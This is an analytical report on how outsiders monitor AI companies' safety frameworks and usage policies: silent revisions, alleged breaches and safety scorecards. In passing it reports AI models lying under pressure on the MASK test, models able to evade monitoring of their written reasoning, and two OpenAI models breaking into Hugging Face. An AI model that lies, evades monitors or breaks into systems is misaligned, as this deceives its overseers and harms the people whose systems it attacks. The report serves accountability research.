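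A broad ban can be easy to check and still be a bad rule. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery that presented a risk of death or injury, but didn't define "heavy machinery". Klyman notes that a company turning spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken this rule. Klyman also listed Anthropic among nine developers that banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying in 2024. Anthropic now bans particular kinds of political deception instead, such as automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. This lets an honest campaign use Claude to write a leaflet. But an outsider who finds the leaflet now has to judge whether it is misleading, while under the earlier ban it would have been enough to show that Claude wrote it.

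Legal exposure is a less convincing argument for vague wording. California's fines for breaking a safety framework give companies a reason to promise less, but Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. Vague wording doesn't reliably protect a company either, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model showed. It also burdens honest customers, but not people who intend to ignore the rules. Davidson and colleagues describe researchers having to guess whether their work is allowed.

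Replacing every vague word with a number would be a mistake. If Anthropic changed "meaningfully review" to "review for at least two minutes", outsiders would agree on whether a manager had complied, but the manager could comply by staring at a screen for two minutes. A record of the review would help more than a stricter definition. If it showed that the manager had approved 200 rankings in four minutes without changing any, most people would agree that the review was not meaningful.

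## Do outsiders notice when a policy changes?

A checkable rule is useful only while it stays in force, and an AI company can replace it by editing a web page. People who read only the new text may never learn that the rule used to be stricter. To notice a change, someone needs a copy of the old text, a way to compare it with the new one, and a reason to look.

### How outsiders find changes

The old copy often comes from a web archive such as the nonprofit Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages that anyone can open. Companies also keep many old versions online, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, set out to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and took 14 files from the Internet Archive. Zhu could not obtain three related documents because Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions of the Frontier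 Compliance Framework it uses for SB 53. Anthropic still publishes a list of what changed between those versions, but readers can no longer check the list against the texts.

Archived copies also reveal edits that leave the version number unchanged. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that equal the most capable ones without exceeding them.

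Software can then match the wording that two copies share and highlight the rest as deleted or added. This works well for small edits. When a company rewrites a whole page, the software highlights nearly everything, and a person has to work out which rules have changed.

Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, has automated the first part of this work. Its generative AI collection, which started on 11 November 2025, covers 56 documents from 12 services. Software on a server in Bremen checks each document twice a day, which should date most changes to within half a day. The collection covers English texts for the European Union, so it could miss an edit made only for American customers.

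The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a public log called Watchtower, which covers changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Some entries concern edits that the companies never announced. Unlike Open Terms Archive, which mainly preserves texts for others to analyse, the Midas Project picks out the changes it considers important and publishes its reasoning.

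### Three deletions and who found them

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. That day OpenAI published a rewritten page that still told users not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer banned military use. In a blog post quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI said it had made its policies "more readable" and added guidance for particular services.

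OpenAI's deletion of its ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare" went mostly unnoticed for two days, according to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Intercept then revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The site was already following the subject and had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban.

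OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, but declined to say whether the new text ruled out all military use. Felix later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Readers could not have guessed this purpose from the phrase "more readable", and it emerged through the reporter's questions. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who reviewed the change for the site, thought the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development.

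A year later, on 4 February 2025, Google removed a list from its AI principles of four kinds of application it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Google wrote the principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

Several newsrooms reported within a day that Google had removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) compared the AI principles page with an Internet Archive copy from 30 January. Love, Solon and Alba's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025) relied on screenshots. The privacy group EPIC credited the magazine WIRED in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

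Google had published a blog post about its principles the same day, which probably helped reporters notice. In it, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that AI had become much more widespread and that companies in democracies should support national security. They did not mention the abandoned promises, according to *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*, an AFP report published by Daily Sabah. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post. Google did not answer a separate request for specifics on weapons and surveillance.

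In March 2025 the Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed from its website the commitments it made to the White House in 2023. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Outsiders could detect the removal by comparing web pages, but they had to ask the company whether the commitments still stood. This was the least serious of the three cases, because deleting the text from a website doesn't withdraw the commitments. Anthropic now has a page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments.

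All three deletions concerned promises short and striking enough for a headline. A reporter who remembers that OpenAI banned military use will notice when the word "military" disappears, even from a page OpenAI has completely rewritten. Few people would remember the review schedule a company had promised for its safety framework.

### A weakening that Anthropic announced

Anthropic handled a larger retreat more openly. On 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety framework it first published in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions implied Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version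 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic's staff defended the decision in public. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Futurism). Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal explanation the same day. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He also argued that the old policy had put staff under heavy pressure to declare that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting otherwise could have forced a costly pause.

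Critics could therefore attack the decision without first proving that it had happened. The Center for AI Safety objected in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that Anthropic had dropped a core commitment and would encourage others to loosen theirs. Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first but became more favourable. They concluded that admitting real constraints was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the addition of regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a public list of safety goals.

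Even so, Anthropic did not publish a redline of version 3.0, which it calls a "comprehensive rewrite". Its page of current and past versions has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but only the new text and Anthropic's reasons for 3.0. Readers had to find the smaller changes themselves. Williams and Freund noticed, for example, that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why.

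Other readers thought some of the wording was unclear, and Anthropic revised it in version 3.1 five weeks later. One danger threshold depended on AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, since some readers might have taken it to mean researchers' productivity.

Anthropic had given no such explanation when it softened the pause promise earlier. In 2023 it committed to pause if it could not meet its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", though a narrower commitment to pause training stayed in the policy until 2026. Zhu found no mention of the replacement in Anthropic's 4,710-word account of the 2024 revision.

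### Measuring what companies leave out

Zhu's study is the first to measure how often this happens. Zhu traced every commitment through twelve revisions of seven companies' safety frameworks. The study covers 710 commitments in all, including new ones. For each revision, the procedure had four steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version.
2. Find its counterpart in the newer version, and look for commitments that are new.
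3. Decide whether each difference is material. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
4. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and decide whether somebody who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

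The last step has three possible answers: announced, partly announced or silent. Meta *announced* a change when it recorded in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft *partly announced* a change when it told readers only that it was "adjusting the update cadence". It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to every twelve. OpenAI made a *silent* change when it turned its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" into an optional clause and did not mention this in its list of twelve other changes.

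Zhu calculates two versions of the silent revision rate, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 31% (27 of 86). One unannounced change ended a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits to a different document without saying in its announcement where they had gone.

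Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were silent on the strict standard (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient standard (26% to 35%). A reader who relied on the companies' accounts would have properly learned of about a third of the changes. For another third, the reader would have known roughly where to look but not what had changed.

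xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the rate. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

These rates show how much of the work of finding changes companies leave to outsiders, not how many changes outsiders miss. Someone monitoring a policy could catch an unannounced change the same day, and even an announced change could go unnoticed. No published study appears to have measured what share of changes outsiders notice.

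### Which changes stay silent

Of the 306 material changes that Zhu could trace to an older commitment, 230 (75%) weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework. That share excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share to about 48%, but that would be too generous because some additions replaced stronger promises. The 75% figure is better evidence about what happened to existing promises than about whether whole frameworks became weaker. It also includes 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, which Zhu classed as weakenings by rule. Leaving them out entirely lowers the share to 70%.

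Companies were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, which counts only changes that companies said nothing about, the figures were 33% and 30%. The gap on the strict standard is therefore mainly due to how companies described the changes they did mention. They more often failed to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger.

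The evidence for this gap is moderate. A standard test gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce it, but the test treats changes in the same revision as independent, and the same people usually wrote about all of them. It is safer to count revisions instead of individual changes. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, and a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time if direction made no difference. Some of the comparisons also involve very few changes. OpenAI's revision, for example, had only two strengthenings.

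Zhu considers two explanations. One is that the people who write a changelog may record what they set out to do and overlook details that changed along the way. That would leave many gaps, but it would not make changes that weaken a policy especially likely to be left out. The other is that organisations may prefer to publicise what they add. Zhu does not infer that they intend to conceal anything, because staff who are proud of a new safety report may simply write about that.

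### Why a list helps more than a long explanation

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at more than 14,000 words, yet two-thirds of the changes counted as silent under the strict standard. Google DeepMind described its version 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest share of silent changes, at half.

| Revision | Main form of account | Words | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
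|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
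| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, companies that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation with the number of words was weaker, at −0.24. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual level, which for eight revisions requires about 0.74 in either direction. Lists as a group did only slightly better than prose, with 61% silent compared with 70%, and the difference could be due to chance.

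The statistics are therefore suggestive at best, but lists of changes should still help, because each entry has to identify a particular change that readers can look up. Without a list, a company can explain at length why it loosened its commitments and never say which ones.

A vague entry loses that advantage, as Microsoft's "adjusting the update cadence" did. A prose description of a change can be just as vague. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It later announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which most readers would take to mean it had made them more precise, but it had removed both the example and the dates from this one, leaving only "historical rates".

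Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero because a redline shows every edit. To test this, Zhu traced the changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had described as two minor clarifications and some smaller style edits. By Zhu's broad definition, five of 61 commitments had changed materially. Four were weaker and one was new, and all five changes appear in the redline. By the strict standard, a reader with only Anthropic's written accounts would have missed two of them.

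But readers of a redline still have to work out which changes matter. Anthropic's redline marked 15 passages, six of them for editorial changes such as the new date and version number. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing showing whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 would probably have been mostly crossed-out text. A list of each change and its direction would be more useful there, and Zhu proposes that the law require one.

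The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to judge the law's effect, but the result is consistent with the law's wording, since a company can give the required justification without listing what it changed.

### How reliable is the coding?

Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes, expected to find silent ones, and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model did much of the initial classification, and Claude models ran the checks. No second person classified the changes independently, and related models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

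Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, so there is also a possible conflict of interest. The strict rate is 62% for Anthropic and 66% for the other companies combined, so there is no obvious favouritism.

The hardest decision was whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on this question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The models' strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were still close to Zhu's 58%.

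The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because about 80 changes went from silent to partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partly announced changes, fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore much less sensitive than the lenient rate to how generously one reads a company's hints.

Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text into commitments. Suppose a company announces one change and says nothing about a rewritten testing rule. Half the changes are silent if the rule counts as one commitment, and three-quarters are if it counts as three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

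Between half and two-thirds is a fair summary of the strict results. Nobody knows whether that is unusual, because Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries.

### Changes to usage policies

Zhu studied only safety frameworks. Usage policies can also change without announcement, as when OpenAI deleted its military ban, but no published study appears to have calculated how often this happens.

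Anthropic's latest usage policy revision gives some idea of what a reader can find by comparing versions. The company published a prose summary, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), on 8 October, five weeks before the new policy took effect. The summary describes most of the updates as clarifications and explains, among other things, that Anthropic had gathered scattered rules on deceptive campaigns into one section.

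Rijo (2026), a trade journalist who covers marketing, then compared the old and new wording in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found that some rules had become stricter and others looser. Anthropic had banned building networks of fake sites to influence search engines and AI answers. It had dropped a ban on targeting voters with personal data, and it no longer classed automatically published content as a high-risk use needing human review. Anthropic can also now suspend a customer if it suspects a violation, whereas under the old policy it had to "learn" of one.

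Measuring how often companies change their usage policies without saying so would mean checking every change against the company's own summary, as Zhu did for safety frameworks. The texts are easy to get. Anthropic links to the previous version at the top of its policy, and Open Terms Archive has been storing copies of AI companies' terms for a year. Finding someone to read them may be harder. Rijo had a reason to read a 17-page policy, because marketers need to know what they may do with Claude. Some rules, such as those protecting the public from surveillance, matter to no particular trade, so noticing changes to them depends more on monitors like the Midas Project.

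## What alleged breaches have been found from public documents?

Monitors also check whether companies keep the promises they have left in place. In four recent cases, the Midas Project alleged a breach after comparing a company's safety framework with what the company later published about a new model. None of the four cases involved a usage policy. Each company replied that it had kept its promise or that the rule did not apply.

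### xAI's limit on lying

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. The new version included an unusually specific rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher responds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own.

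This is the clearest of the four cases because xAI does not dispute the numbers. The only question is whether the limit covered coding models, and xAI could have written an exemption for them into the framework it had published a week earlier.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it measures dishonesty.) A pass that narrow means little. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score of 49% by about three points either way, so a second run might have put the model over the limit.

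### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists dangerous capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this rating activated "the associated safeguards". Much later, the card says that OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. A note then calls the wording of OpenAI's safety framework "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require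 the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because neither its tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view, according to Gallagher.

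The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table's column on risks, while the column on safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard need only apply where its matching risk exists, but a reader who wanted to know what the company had to do would look in the safeguards column.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, summarised the rule much as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably". The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, though the rule's wording is less clear than some critics suggest.

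Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. According to the same system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and saw it continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This is some evidence of long-range autonomy, but it doesn't prove autonomy in OpenAI's sense, since the government's experts may have been directing the work.

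OpenAI also applied different standards to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It could not rule out long-range autonomy with a robust test either, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

OpenAI kept its interpretation for its next model that March. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card again linked the internal risks to long-range autonomy and again relied on substitute tests. It added that similar models had shown limited ability to stay coherent and pursue a goal when OpenAI's staff used them. In February, OpenAI had promised to make the rule's meaning explicit in a later version of the framework. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

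Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing its clarification as an amendment before it released the model.

### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's safety framework commits the company to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

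The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's term for a system card). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that people had been using a model Google had not announced for seven days.

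That inference is plausible but unproven. Deep Think uses more computation on each problem than the standard model, which could explain part of the jump, and the two releases could have been close together for other reasons. Also, the rule as Gallagher quotes it requires Google to evaluate the model but not to publish the results. If the additional tests were thorough and came before the launch, Google kept that promise, although its first answer may still have misled the people who asked.

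This allegation has the weakest public evidence of the four. Gallagher's account comes from the group that made the allegation, and only Google knows which model was running.

### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI defined tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities, numbered one to three, for every risk except manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". It also said it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches".

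OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards mentions the tiers or has sections matching the four risks. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It described the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices match what regulators require. In that document, however, OpenAI had named the newer framework, not the older one, as its framework for California's law.

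OpenAI's wording does not clearly commit it to publishing a tier for every model. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish "details" of its assessments without saying that these would include the tier. It could also publish those details in "other reporting", so a tier's absence from a system card does not prove a breach on its own. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Either it assigned tiers to these three models and did not publish them, or it skipped a step in its own procedure, which would be more serious.

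The public lost more information about some risks than about others. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older framework, which defines Critical in almost the same words as the newer framework defines tier three. A reader can therefore work out the missing tier by comparing the two documents.

No such translation exists for loss of control, because the older framework has no matching category. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning, largely in tests where the company had told them to try. The second tier for loss of control includes this ability, but also requires that a model evade detection reliably under many kinds of test and match a human expert on long tasks. Outsiders could therefore read about a worrying result without learning how dangerous OpenAI judged the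 model to be overall.

The allegation reached the press on 14 September, about three months after the first card without tiers. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation had taken five days. One likely reason for the difference is that a note from OpenAI had drawn attention to the earlier problem. To notice a missing section, a reader has to remember that it should be there.

### What comparing documents can catch

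In all four cases, outsiders compared one published text with another and found serious reason to ask whether a company had broken a commitment, but they usually couldn't determine from the texts alone whether it had.

| Model | What the two sides dispute | What would settle it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Whether the limit covered coding models | The framework's wording | Yes |
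| GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether the rule depended on autonomy, and whether the model had it | Records of how OpenAI drafted the rule, and a reliable test of autonomy | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Which model it ran on, and what Google tested before launch | Google's version records and dated test results | No |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Whether OpenAI had to publish tiers, and whether it assigned any | The framework's wording, then OpenAI's internal reports | Partly |

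Checking public documents reveals missing paperwork more readily than unsafe conduct. A company that tests a model carefully but forgets to publish a risk tier would appear to have broken its promise, while one that tests carelessly but publishes a tier for every risk would not. The xAI case came closest to showing unsafe conduct, because the document recorded a dangerous result and the company released the model anyway.

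The method also depends on companies being candid. Outsiders knew that OpenAI's internal monitoring fell short because OpenAI wrote that it did. If the company had left out that paragraph, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. A company may therefore have more alleged breaches just because it publishes more.

A company cannot breach a promise it has already withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development.

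Incidents occasionally give outsiders better evidence than documents do. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) discusses whether they had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought "a plain reading" put the models there, since they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. One definition of Critical requires such flaws in "many" well-defended systems, which a single break-in would not show. The other fits the incident better, because it requires only that a model given a general goal carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether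 the models had reached Critical.

The four cases can't show how often companies break their frameworks, because the Midas Project selected them all. To estimate a rate, someone would have to check the same promises at every company and record both the kept and the broken ones.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had made these commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Eight companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

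The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

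The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7%.)

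The two scorers agreed on 76% of the initial scores, compared with the 50% expected if each had given out half the points at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta got the point for this commitment because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

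Some high scores are also inflated because they include companies that the promise did not affect. The average for watermarking, which marks audio or images as AI-made, was 92%, but half the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and many of those got full marks anyway. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84%.

The study touches on usage policies through an indicator for whether a company reports inappropriate uses of its models, but no indicator covers whether the company stops those uses. Every company except Apple met the reporting indicator, which made it one of the easiest to meet.

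### When a low score only means silence

Apart from the one on public reporting, the White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of what they had done. A zero in Wang's study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could get a zero for a promise it had kept. Suppose one company keeps 24 of the 30 promises but publicly documents only 12, while another keeps 15 and documents them all. The first would score 40% and the second 50%.

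A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without great risk.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this difficulty because it measures only disclosure. It rates developers on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects on society. If a company scores badly, the public lacks the information. Wang's team based its method on the index's 2023 edition but used disclosure as evidence of companies' conduct, which is a harder inference.

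### Grading nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best, against fixed standards instead of against one another. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

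| Company | Grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The letter grades make small differences look larger. On the American scale the institute uses, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B- and OpenAI 0.02 short of a C+. OpenAI had received a C+ the previous winter, so its decline may have been slight.

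The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the experts more to credit. Companies with more to show may also be more willing to reply. But the survey probably doesn't explain most of the ranking, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, so a false claim could raise a company's grade in its index. However, four of the index's nine indicators of current harm come from benchmarks of how models behave rather than from company disclosures.

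Other indicators have little to do with keeping promises. Under one of them, a company that had kept every commitment could still lose marks for declining to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

OpenAI had the highest marks for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers, but the experts graded it before the Hugging Face break-in. They did see a related weakness, and the report recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before, rather than after, it deploys a model widely among its own staff.

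Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in Wang's study, in the index, and in the scoring of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI. But the three results are not independent. All three teams relied heavily on what the companies had published, and the index's area on safety frameworks used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

### Objections to the grades

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. It argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe is also a risk.

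The complaint is fair for some indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have also released open models, and all three finished in the bottom five. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and the institute's first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full framework and its governance structure.

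Another objection concerns the graders. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that panel members including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share its concerns. Another panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds influence their judgement.

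A panel worried about catastrophe would probably give every company a lower grade, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. The panel's views therefore matter more to the claim that no company deserves better than a C+ than to the claim that Anthropic did better than xAI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, pointed out that companies showed little interest in its survey at first but more than half now answer it. He took this as a sign that they care about the results.

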